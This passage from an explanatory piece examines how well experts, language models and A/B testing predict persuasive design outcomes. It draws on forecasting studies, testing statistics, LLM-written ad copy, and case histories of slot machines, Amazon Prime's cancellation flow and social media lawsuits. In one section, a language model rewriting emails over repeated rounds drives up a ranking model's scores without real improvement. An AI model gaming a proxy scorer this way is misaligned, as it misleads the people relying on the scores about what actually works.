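Within a single election, the main features together explained up to about a third of the variation in the advertisements' success, and in some cases none of it. Features that predicted success in the 2018 races failed to do so in comparable races in 2020, so a consultant who relied on the 2018 results would have given bad advice in 2020. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that voters interpret each advertisement in light of current events and the opponent's latest statements, which keep changing.

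This is a serious problem for the view that knowing the principles is enough. A list of features is cruder than a strategist's view of a whole advertisement, so the archive alone can't rule out that good judgement works better than theories do. But the practitioners in Broockman and Kalla's experiment read the complete messages, and their judgement did not help them much.

### Where experts did better

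Experts made much better forecasts in a deliberately simple experiment. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) had nearly 10,000 online workers press two keys alternately for ten minutes. They split the workers into 18 groups with different incentives, such as pay per hundred points, delayed pay, or a comparison with other workers. The researchers asked 208 academic experts to forecast how many points people would score in 15 of the groups. The experts' average forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and were off by only 5% of the average score.

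This task was easier than forecasting gym visits. The experts saw the results for three levels of pay before they forecast the rest, so they knew roughly how large the scores were and how much money changed them. The results were precise because each group had about 550 workers doing the same task. The task was also short, which left little time for events in the workers' lives to interfere. The instructions differed by only about a paragraph, so forecasters could compare the incentives directly. Someone designing a new web page has none of these advantages unless they have already tested similar pages on the same users.

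The average forecast also beat 96% of the individual experts, because one person's overestimate offset another's underestimate. Averaging just five experts was much more accurate than relying on one. The typical correlation between an individual forecaster's ranking and the true one was about 0.4. By the same arithmetic as for the flu messages, a single forecaster, such as a consultant hired by a company, would put roughly 63% of pairs in the right order, compared with about 80% for the averaged forecasts.

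Undergraduates, business students and online workers ranked the incentives as well as the experts did, and the online workers' average ranking had a 0.95 correlation with the true ranking. The experts were better only at judging the overall level of the scores. DellaVigna and Pope found that seniority, citations and having written about the topic did not make the academics more accurate.

The experts' knowledge of psychology may not have added much either. Bowen drew a straight line through the three results the experts had seen, assuming that only the amount of pay affects how hard people work. Individual economists were no more accurate than this line. They expected a two-week delay in payment to reduce the score by 71 points, but it fell by 25. They were right that people care less about later rewards, but they overestimated the effect. Bowen scored the economists individually, so their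 averaged forecast may still be more accurate than the line.

The key-pressing results also hold more widely. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) covers 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, with results for 66 of the projects. The average forecast was too high but still quite predictive. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. Some people did consistently well across studies, but finding them takes a record of past forecasts. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to people with good records.

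### Language models as forecasters

A language model is trained on far more text about human behaviour than any consultant has read, and it can forecast thousands of experiments for little money. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. They gave the model the material participants had seen and had it simulate the responses of a range of Americans. They took the difference between two groups' simulated answers as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated with the results at 0.85, matching or exceeding the accuracy of human forecasters.

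GPT-4 could have achieved this by remembering published results, so the researchers looked separately at studies that had not been published or posted online when its training data ended. The later version of the paper, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), reports that the correlation remained high for these studies. Memory of their results can't explain that, although the model may well have learned from similar earlier experiments, as human experts do.

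In this version, which covers 469 effects, the model was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people, which is a demanding comparison because pooling helps so much. A designer with access to a model can therefore get something like the judgement of a crowd without assembling one. The model also overestimated the size of effects, as the crowd did.

A correlation of 0.85 would put about 82% of pairs in the right order, but a designer choosing between versions of one page shouldn't expect that accuracy. The correlation pools effects from 70 experiments on different subjects, so part of it can come from the model predicting which subjects people are easily moved on. That ability doesn't help rank treatments in a megastudy, where every treatment has the same aim. Across 15 megastudies with 606 effects, the researchers found lower correlations, although the model still did about as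 well as pooled experts.

Newer models have also made useful forecasts from written plans. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models researchers' registered study plans, nearly all for randomised trials. The models had to predict the size of each effect directly instead of simulating participants. Vivalt could match 1,459 questions from 36 papers to the eventual results closely enough to score the forecasts. On the 862 questions from papers released since May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.040 for a rule that always predicts zero. The models therefore did better than the kind of rule that had outperformed Bowen's experts. However, Vivalt did not compare the models with people who had forecast the same studies.

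Her checks for memorised results were unusually thorough. She used only papers whose findings first became public after the model's stated training cutoff, gave the models no web access, and required them to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the papers she kept, but some for papers she had excluded because their findings had been disclosed earlier. She also inspected papers with suspiciously exact forecasts, and repeated the analysis without each paper in turn and without the best-forecast papers.

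More capable models tended to forecast better, but the gains were modest. On the same papers, the older GPT-5.1 had an error of 0.030, and the four models between it and Astra had errors of 0.023 to 0.024. Forecasts also tended to be more accurate when study plans were longer, so a designer might gain as much from describing a page and its audience fully as from using the newest model. However, Vivalt did not vary the length of the same plan to test this.

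Behaviour may be harder for models to predict than opinion. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026), three small, older models simulated 59,508 participants in an experiment on climate change across 62 countries. The models' simulated answers were almost as close to the real ones as those of standard regressions fitted to human data. But the models' predicted effects were off by about 9 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Errors were largest for environmental action, which the experiment measured separately from belief and support for policy.

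The models seemed to overestimate how closely people's actions follow their opinions. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the real participants but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite case, the model's predictions for opinions generally moved in the expected direction, but its predictions for action showed no consistent pattern. This weakness matters for persuasive design because a shop gains little if people approve of a product but don't buy it. However, large errors in small models don't show that current models have the same problem.

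Training a model on past experiments can also improve it. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a relatively small model, with 14 billion parameters, on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies it had not seen, its answers matched the spread of human answers 26% better than before the training, or 36% better according to another version of the paper. But Li and Ji found that choosing prompts for how realistic the answers were usually made the predicted effects less accurate.

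These tests cover surveys, academic field experiments and economic trials, so it's uncertain how well models would forecast a company's A/B tests, where the differences may be very small. On the British organ donor page, the gain from 2.3% to 3.2% of visitors equals about 0.06 standard deviations. Astra's median error in Vivalt's study was 0.053, nearly as large as that gain. Its errors might be smaller on pages where all effects are small, but it would need to be much more precise to pick out the winning sentence. The organ donor test had 1,085,322 participants, according to Collins, or about 136,000 for each of the eight versions if split evenly. That is enough to measure the gain to within roughly 0.12 percentage points.

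## Testing many versions and keeping what works

The team behind the organ donor page did not need to predict which of its eight versions would work best, because it could count the registrations from each. By measuring results, a poor forecaster can end up with a better page than a good forecaster who has to guess. Testing requires enough visitors, though, and it improves only what the team chooses to measure.

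### An A/B test, step by step

Suppose 5% of a shop's visitors buy something, and the owner wants to know whether a new product page would do better. Before the test, the owner chooses a metric, here the share of visitors who buy, and the smallest gain worth finding, say 0.25 percentage points. A program then randomly assigns each visitor to the old or the new page, stores the assignment so that returning visitors see the same page, and records whether they buy anything. Once the planned number of visitors has arrived, the owner compares the two purchase rates and adopts the new page if its lead is larger than chance would likely produce.

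A rule of thumb gives the number of visitors needed for each version:

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the current purchase rate and d is the smallest gain worth finding, both as proportions. With p = 0.05 and d = 0.0025, the rule gives 16 × 0.0475 / 0.00000625, or 121,600 visitors per version.

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer explain where the 16 comes from in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (2022). The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference. By convention, a difference is statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good pages would differ by that much only 5% of the time. If the true gain were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance error would push the measured gain below that threshold in half of all tests. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the true gain must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Both groups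 contribute chance error, which doubles the number of visitors needed in each, and 2 × 2.8² is about 16. In the shop's test the standard error is 0.09 pp, so the new page has to lead by at least 0.17 pp for the result to be significant.

The rule divides by the square of d, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many visitors, or 486,400 per version.

### What selection is worth

If a designer has k versions and keeps the one that looks best, the expected gain over a version picked at random is

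r × t × E(k)

The spread t is the standard deviation of the versions' true effects. E(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it is about 1.54 for ten draws. The designer's signal, which can be a hunch or a test result, has a correlation of r with the true effects.

If ten versions have a spread t of 1 pp, a designer whose hunches are barely better than chance (r = 0.1) can expect to gain 0.1 × 1 × 1.54, or about 0.15 pp. If the designer instead tests the versions and measures each one's purchase rate with a standard error s of 0.5 pp, r is t/√(t² + s²), or about 0.89, and the expected gain is about 1.4 pp, nine times as much. At a purchase rate of 5%, this precision takes about 1,900 visitors per version, far fewer than the rule of thumb requires, because the designer is choosing a good version from widely differing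 ones, not trying to prove a small difference between two.

The same arithmetic shows how many visitors a test needs to match a forecaster's insight. In the key-pressing experiment, a typical forecaster's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true ranking. On the shop's page, a test with about 90 visitors per version would be just as informative if the spread is 1 pp. But that spread is generous, because most versions would then sell to between 3% and 7% of visitors. If the spread is only 0.1 pp, matching the same forecaster takes about 9,000 visitors per version, and a test with 1,900 visitors per version gains just 0.03 pp. Insight is therefore hardest to replace with testing when the versions differ little and the page has few visitors.

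The formula assumes that both the true effects and the measurement errors follow bell curves and are independent from one version to the next. Ten rewordings of one idea tend to succeed or fail together, so they offer less choice than ten separate ideas. If most ideas have no effect and a rare one has a large effect, trying more versions yields a larger gain than the formula implies.

Testing more versions brings diminishing returns. For k = 100, E(k) is about 2.51, so a test with ten times as many versions and visitors gains about 2.2 pp instead of 1.4. If the shop divides the original 19,000 visitors among all 100 versions, each version gets 190, r drops to 0.53 and the expected gain is about 1.3 pp, slightly less than from testing ten.

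### Shifting traffic during the test

An ordinary A/B test sends half the visitors to the worse page until the test ends. A bandit algorithm shifts traffic towards the better-performing options during the test. Thompson sampling, a widely used bandit algorithm, is simple enough to work through by hand.

Suppose a news site has shown headlines A and B to 1,000 readers each, and A got 10 clicks while B got 16. For each headline, the program keeps a probability curve for the true click rate. If it starts by treating all click rates as equally likely, the curve after c clicks from n readers is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + c and 1 + n − c, which peaks at the observed rate and narrows as more readers arrive. For every new reader, the program draws one random value from each curve and shows the headline with the higher value. With these counts, B's value is higher about 88% of the time,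 so about 88% of the next readers see B. As more clicks come in, A's share shrinks towards zero if B keeps its lead, but recovers if that lead was just luck.

This program needs two counts for each headline and a source of random numbers. It uses no information about readers' minds, or even about the words of the headlines.

Bandits mainly reduce the losses from showing people weaker versions during testing. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, simulated Thompson sampling, a bandit method, and an even split using results from a promotional email campaign at Meta. With 100,000 simulated recipients and a wide choice of emails, both methods found an email that beat the best human-written one in essentially every run. But the even split sent weaker emails to more people. On average, its open rate fell short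 of the best email's by 0.44 times the typical human-written email's open rate, compared with 0.16 times for Thompson sampling.

### How often ideas succeed

Large technology firms run so many tests that selection is routine. Companies such as Amazon, Google and Netflix run thousands to tens of thousands of experiments a year, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020). Few ideas improve the chosen metric, according to figures collected by Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer. The table gives these figures and the share of statistically significant winners that would be false. Power is the chance that a test detects a real effect.

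| Company or product | Ideas that succeed | False winners at 80% power | False winners at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

Kohavi and colleagues offer these figures only as rough estimates because the firms count success in different ways. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) reported that about a third of ideas at Microsoft made a significant improvement, a third made no significant difference and a third made things significantly worse. Teams had believed in these ideas enough to build them, so a firm that launched everything its staff proposed would have done a good deal of damage.

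The low success rates are good evidence that professionals are poor at predicting which changes will work, but they don't measure skill directly. A product that engineers have tuned for ten years has few easy improvements left, and the same people might succeed far more often on a new one.

Headlines are a simpler case because an editor can write several in a few minutes. The website Upworthy tested its headlines and preview images on readers and later released the results. *TEA-Time* (2026) reports that the archive contains 32,487 tests of 150,817 headline-and-image packages between January 2013 and April 2015, with more than 538 million assignments of readers to packages. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) reports that the median test had four packages, 14,342 impressions and 201 clicks. By the rule of thumb, a test of that size could reliably detect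 only differences of about 0.8 percentage points or more on a click rate of 1.4%, so the better headline would have to attract over 50% more clicks.

Different headlines for the same article often get measurably different click rates. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) compared headlines that introduced the same article with the same image. In 67% of 4,305 tests, at least one pair of headlines differed significantly, whereas chance alone would produce such a pair in about a fifth of tests with four headlines. One article about Batman's mental health got clicks from 1.20% of readers under one headline and 0.27% under another. When headlines differ this much, an editor with no theory of what makes people click can do well by testing four and keeping the one that gets the highest click rate.

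### Small audiences and lucky winners

The false winners in the table follow from arithmetic. Suppose a firm tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 really work. With 80% power, it finds 80 of them. Of the 900 useless ideas, 2.5% will look significantly better by luck, so about 22 of the firm's 102 apparent winners are false. If the tests are so small that power is only 20%, the firm finds just 20 of the good ideas, fewer than the 22 or so false winners.

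The website GuessTheTest reported that a new landing page had raised conversions by 337%, based on a test in which the old page converted 3 of 82 visitors and the new one 12 of 75. Kohavi and colleagues, who had together worked on tens of thousands of tests, had never seen an improvement close to that size. They calculated that detecting even a 10% relative improvement would have taken 41,642 visitors per version, and that the actual test had about a 3% chance of detecting one. Even if 33% of tested changes worked, as at Microsoft, such a result would be false 63% of the time.

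The winning version also tends to look better than it is, because luck may have helped it come first (the winner's curse). In the formula's terms, the winner's measured lead over the average version is, on average, 1/r² times its true lead. In the ten-version example with a spread of 1 pp, the designer would measure a lead of about 1.7 pp when the true lead is 1.4 pp. With a spread of 0.1 pp and the same number of visitors, the measured lead would be about 0.8 pp when the true lead is 0.03 pp.

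A version that wins a test by chance often does little harm to the firm that ran the test, since it is probably no worse than the old page. It does more harm to people who copy it. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Vermeer, Kohavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a community project that repeated, on a large scale, eight tests of design patterns that others had reported as successful. The effects were substantially smaller than claimed. Only two were statistically significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction. Vermeer and colleagues think some patterns may work better in certain conditions, but they think it more likely that many of the original tests had less than 50% power and so exaggerated the effects. A designer who relies on case studies instead of testing may therefore copy a pattern that only won by chance.

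### When the metric is wrong

A test can select only for what it measures, which is usually something that happens quickly. The pre-ticked donation box would have won any test that counted new weekly donations, because donors could ask for refunds only after they had been charged. A two-week experiment also misses customers who feel cheated and leave in the third month.

The selection formula also applies when the metric differs from the goal. Suppose a designer measures clicks perfectly, and the versions' effects on clicks have a correlation of 0.3 with their effects on long-term profit. Then r for profit is 0.3, however large the test. If the correlation is −0.2, because the versions that attract clicks also annoy people, choosing the most-clicked of ten versions lowers profit by 0.31 times the spread of the versions' effects on profit. Choosing from 100 lowers it by 0.50 times the spread,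 because the most-clicked of 100 versions tends to annoy people more than the most-clicked of ten.

Some of this selection is already automated. In Deceptive Design's *AI, hypernudging and system-level deceptive patterns*, Brignull describes how Facebook and Google let advertisers upload a set of advertisements and leave the software to pick the winner. He calls this "survival of the fittest". People still write the advertisements, but he expects deceptive patterns to be inevitable if a program with no ethical or legal limits also writes the copy, designs the pages and keeps whatever gets more clicks. His prediction depends on deceptive versions getting more clicks. Where they do, such a system could find a trick question without representing why people misread it.

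### The skill that remains

Testing replaces psychological insight with other skills, including statistics, which even a leading vendor of testing software has gotten wrong. Kohavi and colleagues found that Optimizely's documentation equated a 90% significance threshold with a 10% error rate. But the share of declared winners that are not real improvements also depends on how many of the tested ideas work. If only 10% of them do, that share would be well above 10%.

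The system that assigns visitors to versions and records what they do can fail without anyone noticing. For more than six months in 2013 and early 2014, a misconfigured cache at Upworthy served one package at a time instead of choosing at random for each visitor. A test of two headlines could therefore end up comparing morning readers with evening readers. *TEA-Time* gives the maintainers' estimate that this fault affected roughly 22% of tests in the archive. The maintainers found it in an audit after publishing the data, because the numbers of readers per package did not match an even split. Another safeguard is the A/A test, which shows two groups the same page. If the groups' behaviour differs significantly in much more than 5% of such tests, something in the system is broken.

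Choosing the metric takes the most judgement. Martin, summarising a management article by Kohavi and Stefan Thomke, says the aim is to find short-term measures that predict long-term results. A sample-size rule or a bandit algorithm can't identify these measures, so a firm needs to follow customers for months or understand its business well enough to guess which short-term gains will last.

A large company can build much of this skill into a shared platform, so that an employee who knows little statistics can run a sound test. A small shop can rent similar software, but it may not have enough visitors for a sound test.

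### Language models that write the versions

Until recently, people had to write every version that a test compared. Language models can now draft versions at almost no cost and use test results to write better ones. *TextBO* (2025) describes a loop that generates advertisements, evaluates them and analyses what worked before generating more. A bandit algorithm handles only the evaluation, choosing among versions that already exist.

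Lee and colleagues tested a system of this kind at Meta. A language model wrote five alternatives to a human-written email. A much smaller model, trained on the advertiser's past A/B tests, ranked them, and the language model then wrote five more based on that ranking. The system repeated this many times. After people reviewed the top candidates, 40 went into a test with ten human-written emails. The test used Thompson sampling to divide 5.1 million recipients among the 50 emails.

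The best machine-refined email had a 45.1% higher open rate than the best human-written one, and the six best emails were all machine-refined. In two further campaigns, the best machine-refined message beat the best human one by 46.7% and 36.2%. Much of this large advantage may come from the number of entries, since 40 were machine-refined and only ten were human-written. If both kinds were equally good, machine-refined emails would still take all six top places about one time in four. They also took eight of the top ten places, which matches their 80% share of the entries. The experiment is strong evidence that a firm can gain a lot by testing many cheap drafts, but much weaker evidence that a typical machine draft is better than a typical human one.

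The small ranking model was poor at predicting how individual emails would perform. The email it ranked first came 43rd out of 50 in the test, and the actual winner was 19th in its ranking. Lee and colleagues argue that it was still useful for drawing up a shortlist, because its top 30 included five of the six emails that beat the best human-written one. But 30 emails picked at random from the 50 would include at least five of those six about one time in five. The model may have helped more by removing bad drafts before the test. When a second ranking model, trained on other experiments, was used to score the drafts, one round of rewriting improved them, but the second and third rounds made them worse. By then, the language model was making changes that raised the first ranking model's scores but not the second's.

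Studies with less selection report smaller benefits. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) compared advertisements made by pairs of people with those made by a person and a language model. In its field test on the social network X, with 4.9 million impressions, the two groups showed no baseline difference in clicks, cost per click or viewing time. Each advertisement got only about 2,500 impressions and four clicks, too few to identify the best ones reliably. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) describes search advertisements that a model tailored to individual keywords. In a first test on 3,000 keywords, about 10% of the advertisements did not match the products on the linked page. After changes, a second test on 10,000 keywords raised impressions by 8% on mobile phones and 12% on desktop computers compared with copy written from a template. Impressions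 only count how often the search engine showed an advertisement, so they don't measure whether it persuaded anyone to buy.

### Language models as test users

If drafts take little effort to produce, the number of visitors limits how many can be tested, and several research groups have tried to replace visitors with simulated users. *AgentA/B* (2025) presents a system that gives language models invented personas and sends them to browse two versions of a live website. Its makers stress that it complements tests on real users rather than replacing them.

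Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, tested a language model's predictions against 67 comparisons from past marketing tests at a large e-commerce service. For each comparison, they gave the model the profiles of 1,000 customers who had taken part and asked whether each would click on the old banner and on the new one. The model picked the same winner as the real test in 70% of cases, but always predicting that the new version would win would have been right in 57%. The real results were also so noisy that repeating a test would have produced the same winner only about 69% of the time. They conclude that the agreement is not clear evidence that the simulation can tell better versions from worse ones.

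The simulated customers also reacted too strongly. Hut and Masoero corrected for this by simulating behaviour from before each test, comparing it with what the customers had really done, and adjusting the model's answers. In the 16 experiments where they tried it, the correction reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77. However, they report no matching improvement in choosing the winner, and a designer who wants the best of ten pages needs to rank them correctly more than to estimate the size of each effect.

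Simulations can also understate effects. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) found that a model's raw answers on Upworthy's headlines recovered only 39% of the effect on human readers. Calibration on human data closed the gap. Since the direction of the error can vary by setting, no single correction will work everywhere. Persson and colleagues add that the assumptions behind a correction are hardest to justify for new kinds of change, which is where a firm would most like to avoid a real test.

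Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, shows that if a model that rates outcomes is equally accurate for both versions, its errors only rescale the measured effect. If its accuracy differs between versions, its errors can even reverse the result. Suppose 50% of users are satisfied with the old version and 52% with the new one, and the model wrongly marks 10% of dissatisfied users as satisfied in both groups. If it recognises 90% of satisfied users of the old version but only 80% of those of the new one, the old version will score 50.0% and the new one 46.4%. Schultzberg recommends that firms keep running some randomised tests even after they start to rely on such ratings, because otherwise they can't detect when the ratings stop predicting behaviour.

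Better models make better guesses about which headlines will get more clicks. In Jung and An's test, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 identified the winning headline in 72.1% of 2,892 Upworthy pairs, compared with 53.7% for a small model that had not been trained on clicks. Both scores are inflated because Jung and An chose pairs with clearly different click rates. The small model was also biased toward headlines with question marks, which tended to get fewer clicks.

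A model that predicts poorly can still reduce the number of visitors a test needs if it is used only to choose which drafts to test. Suppose a shop has 100 drafts with a spread of 1 pp and a model whose scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the drafts' true performance. Choosing the winner with the model alone would gain about 1.0 pp. Testing ten random drafts on 19,000 visitors would gain about 1.4 pp. Using the model to pick the ten drafts, then testing them on the same number of visitors, would give an expected gain of nearly 2 pp.

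## The expertise behind engagement products in industry

A company that tests its pages can find a profitable design without knowing why it works. Outsiders rarely learn how much its staff understood, because firms seldom publish their internal research. An anthropologist's fieldwork and a series of American lawsuits have revealed some of what staff knew about gambling machines, Amazon's Prime membership and social media. Staff at these companies may have had a theory of why users respond, practical skill in building products that keep people using them, or measurements showing which changes affect numbers such as sign-ups. Different people can hold each kind of knowledge, and a firm can do well without having all three.

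### Gambling machines

Natasha Dow Schüll, the anthropologist whose account of gambling Brignull compared with *Hooked*, interviewed gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas over many years. In *Addiction by Design* (2012), she describes heavy players who no longer care much about winning and want to stay in what they call "the zone", where the next game absorbs all their attention. The industry's measure, "time on device", is how long a person keeps playing, so it fits these players well. Schüll met many of her gamblers through self-help groups, so the zone may describe them better than it describes occasional gamblers.

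Much of the craft of designing slot machines is arithmetic. Mathematicians draw up a schedule of prizes that determines how much the machine keeps and how the losses feel. If a machine keeps 10% of each $1 stake on average, someone who places 600 bets an hour loses an average of $60 an hour, whether it pays rare jackpots or frequent small prizes. With small prizes, the money runs down more evenly, so fewer players go broke in the first ten minutes. On machines that take bets on many lines at once, a player can stake a dollar, get 40 cents back and see the lights that accompany a real win.

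A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as a jackpot symbol that stops just above the line. On a mechanical reel with 22 positions, each symbol lands on the line in one spin out of 22, on average, and next to it in two. In 1984 the inventor Inge Telnaes patented a way to change these odds. A chip draws a number, say from 1 to 64, and a table assigns each number to a position on the visible reel. If the jackpot symbol has one number and the blank on each side of it has six, the symbol lands on the line in 1.6% of spins and next to it in 19%. Near misses are then twelve times as common as hits, instead of twice as common. Telnaes wrote in the patent that a machine should appear to offer better chances than it does, so he understood which mistake players would make.

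Psychological theory seems to have contributed less. Slot machines had been popular for decades when the psychologist B. F. Skinner used them, in 1953, to illustrate how unpredictable rewards sustain behaviour. He also suggested that near misses encourage people to keep playing, and researchers still disagree about that. Some experiments support him, but *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2020) found that near misses did not keep pigeons or people responding longer than other losses did. A manufacturer can compare the takings of two machines without settling the question.

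Casinos are well placed to make such comparisons because loyalty cards record individual players' bets. Schüll describes a casino company that used these records to estimate how much a particular customer could lose before walking out, and sent an employee over with a small gift as the customer approached that point. Few businesses modelled individuals so closely at the time, but the model required only a history of losses and departures, without any information about what the customer was thinking.

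### Leaving Amazon Prime

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, sued Amazon in 2023 over Prime, a paid membership that includes fast delivery and streaming. The FTC alleged that Amazon enrolled people without their consent and obstructed those who wanted to cancel. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) gives an unusually full account of how a large company designed and tested its sign-up and cancellation pages. However, it presents only the FTC's side, and many of the key percentages are blacked out.

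Enrolling took one or two clicks. Shoppers on their way to the checkout met a page with a large orange button that read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping", and pressing it started a Prime trial. To refuse, they had to find a much less prominent link, which in one version read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". Amazon called the cancellation process Iliad, and ran it in the United States from 2016 until about April 2023 without substantial changes. On a computer, the shortest route was this:

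1. The customer opened the account menu and chose "Prime Membership", the eleventh item in the third column.
2. On the next page, "Manage Membership" revealed three options.
3. The last of these, "End Membership", did not end the membership but opened the cancellation process.
4. The first page showed which Prime services the customer had used, with links to start using them again. Of the three buttons at the bottom, only "Continue to Cancel" led onwards.
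5. The second page offered cheaper ways to pay and put a warning icon beside a notice about what the customer would lose. The customer had to press "Continue to Cancel" again.
6. The third page had five options, including a reminder and a pause. "End Now", at the bottom, cancelled at once. The option above it let the membership run out at the end of the billing period.

Anyone who clicked on a deal or a discount during the cancellation process left it and was still a member. The warning icon and the list of benefits draw on loss aversion, but the extra pages are the main obstacle to cancelling, as the phone-only rule was at the discount club.

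Amazon's measurements were more sophisticated than the pages, though they served a crude goal. According to the FTC, Amazon judged Iliad by the number of cancellations it prevented. That count includes customers the offers persuaded, customers who gave up, and customers who wrongly thought they had cancelled, a problem an internal working group reported. Amazon also had figures for how many people who entered Iliad without cancelling used no Prime services in the next 30 days, but the public version of the complaint omits those figures. Customers won back by a reminder of the benefits would probably have used Prime, so the figures would help distinguish persuasion from obstruction.

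Amazon's own researchers had a good explanation for why people joined Prime by accident, based on watching customers shop, reading complaints and asking people why they had cancelled. A 2018 document explained that the orange button did not make clear that it started a membership, that customers overlooked the link to decline, and that neither the price nor the automatic renewal was prominent. The team then tested clearer wording on a small share of American customers, changing the button to "Start your 30-day FREE trial" and the link to decline to "No Thanks". Sign-ups fell, and the Prime division dropped the project.

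The same thing happened over the next two years. In June 2019, a senior executive told the Prime team to improve the pages "while not hurting signups". In September 2020, the team introduced a proper "No thanks" button and a visible price. By November, Prime was clearly going to miss its financial targets, and executives reversed the changes. The company began making lasting changes in 2021, which the FTC attributes to pressure from American and European regulators.

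A drop in sign-ups does not by itself prove that the missing members had been confused. A plain "No Thanks" also removes a reminder of free delivery, so the clearer page may have lost some people who would have been glad to join. Amazon's surveys are better evidence, because some people who cancelled said they had never meant to sign up.

The researchers who understood the mistake wanted to remove its cause, but the division that kept the design needed only the sign-up figures to do so. An internal memorandum from 2020 identified the flaw in the testing. Experiments used the confusing page as their baseline and counted members, so every clearer page looked like a failure. The company had psychological insight throughout, but that insight was not why the design stayed in place.

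The case never produced a verdict on most of these claims. Judge John Chun ruled against Amazon on one point, finding that it collected billing details before disclosing Prime's terms, according to Courthouse News' *Judge deals Amazon costly defeat ahead of FTC trial* (2025). Because customers could also cancel through customer service, he left a jury to decide whether cancellation was "simple", as the law requires. The trial began on 22 September 2025, and within days Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion to customers, according to Goodwin's *FTC settles with Amazon over enrollment and cancellation processes for Prime memberships* (2025). The two executives still in the case paid nothing. The law firm Willkie (2025) lists the changes Amazon had to make, including a clear button for declining Prime and a way to cancel that resembles the way to join. PBS News' *Amazon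 to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers* quotes Amazon's spokesman as saying that the company and its executives had "always followed the law".

### Social media in court

The first of the social media cases to reach a jury ended in Los Angeles in March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. American law shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers had to challenge the platforms' design. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, they focused on endless feeds, autoplaying videos and notifications, and the court told jurors to disregard the content of the posts.

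These features are easy to explain. An endless feed removes the moment at the end of a page when a reader would decide whether to go on. Autoplay makes watching another video the default. Snapstreaks, which teenagers blamed in a later case against Snapchat, count the consecutive days on which two friends have exchanged messages, so missing a day erases the count they have built up. The makers did not necessarily set out to exploit anything. Aza Raskin, who designed an early form of infinite scroll, told the BBC in 2018 that he had not meant to make people addicted and felt guilty about the result. Other firms could copy infinite scroll just by seeing it in use.

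The testimony in Kaley's case offers more evidence that Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, measured its users' behavior than that it had a theory to explain it. According to The News International's *Addictive by design*, the testimony suggested that Meta prioritized young users because they were more likely to stay for years. To know that, a company has to track groups of users over time and compare how many remain. Mark Zuckerberg also acknowledged internal documents showing that Meta knew children under 13 were using its app. The head of Instagram rejected the word "addiction" for very heavy use and called it "problematic". A company can know who uses its app and how long they stay without knowing which bias keeps a particular child scrolling.

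The defence had some strong points. Meta pointed to Kaley's turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her difficulties. YouTube's data showed that she had averaged one minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos, since its launch in 2020. The endless feed can therefore hardly explain much of her YouTube use, though autoplay and her years on the site before Shorts existed might. The jury found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her problems, and it did not have to find that the platforms were the only cause.

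She won $3 million in damages and another $3 million as punishment. The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta appealed in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube appealed within days, ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports. In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

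A second Los Angeles trial, over claims by two more teenagers, produced no verdict because the defendants settled. TikTok and YouTube had already settled when Meta reached a settlement with the second teenager in late October, just after jury selection began (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). The only Los Angeles jury to have weighed this evidence is therefore the one whose verdict is under appeal. Thousands of similar cases are still pending. The next test trials are due in March 2027, according to Cybernews' *Snap settles teen harm lawsuit over Snapchat’s addictive features*.

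### Seventy-five students

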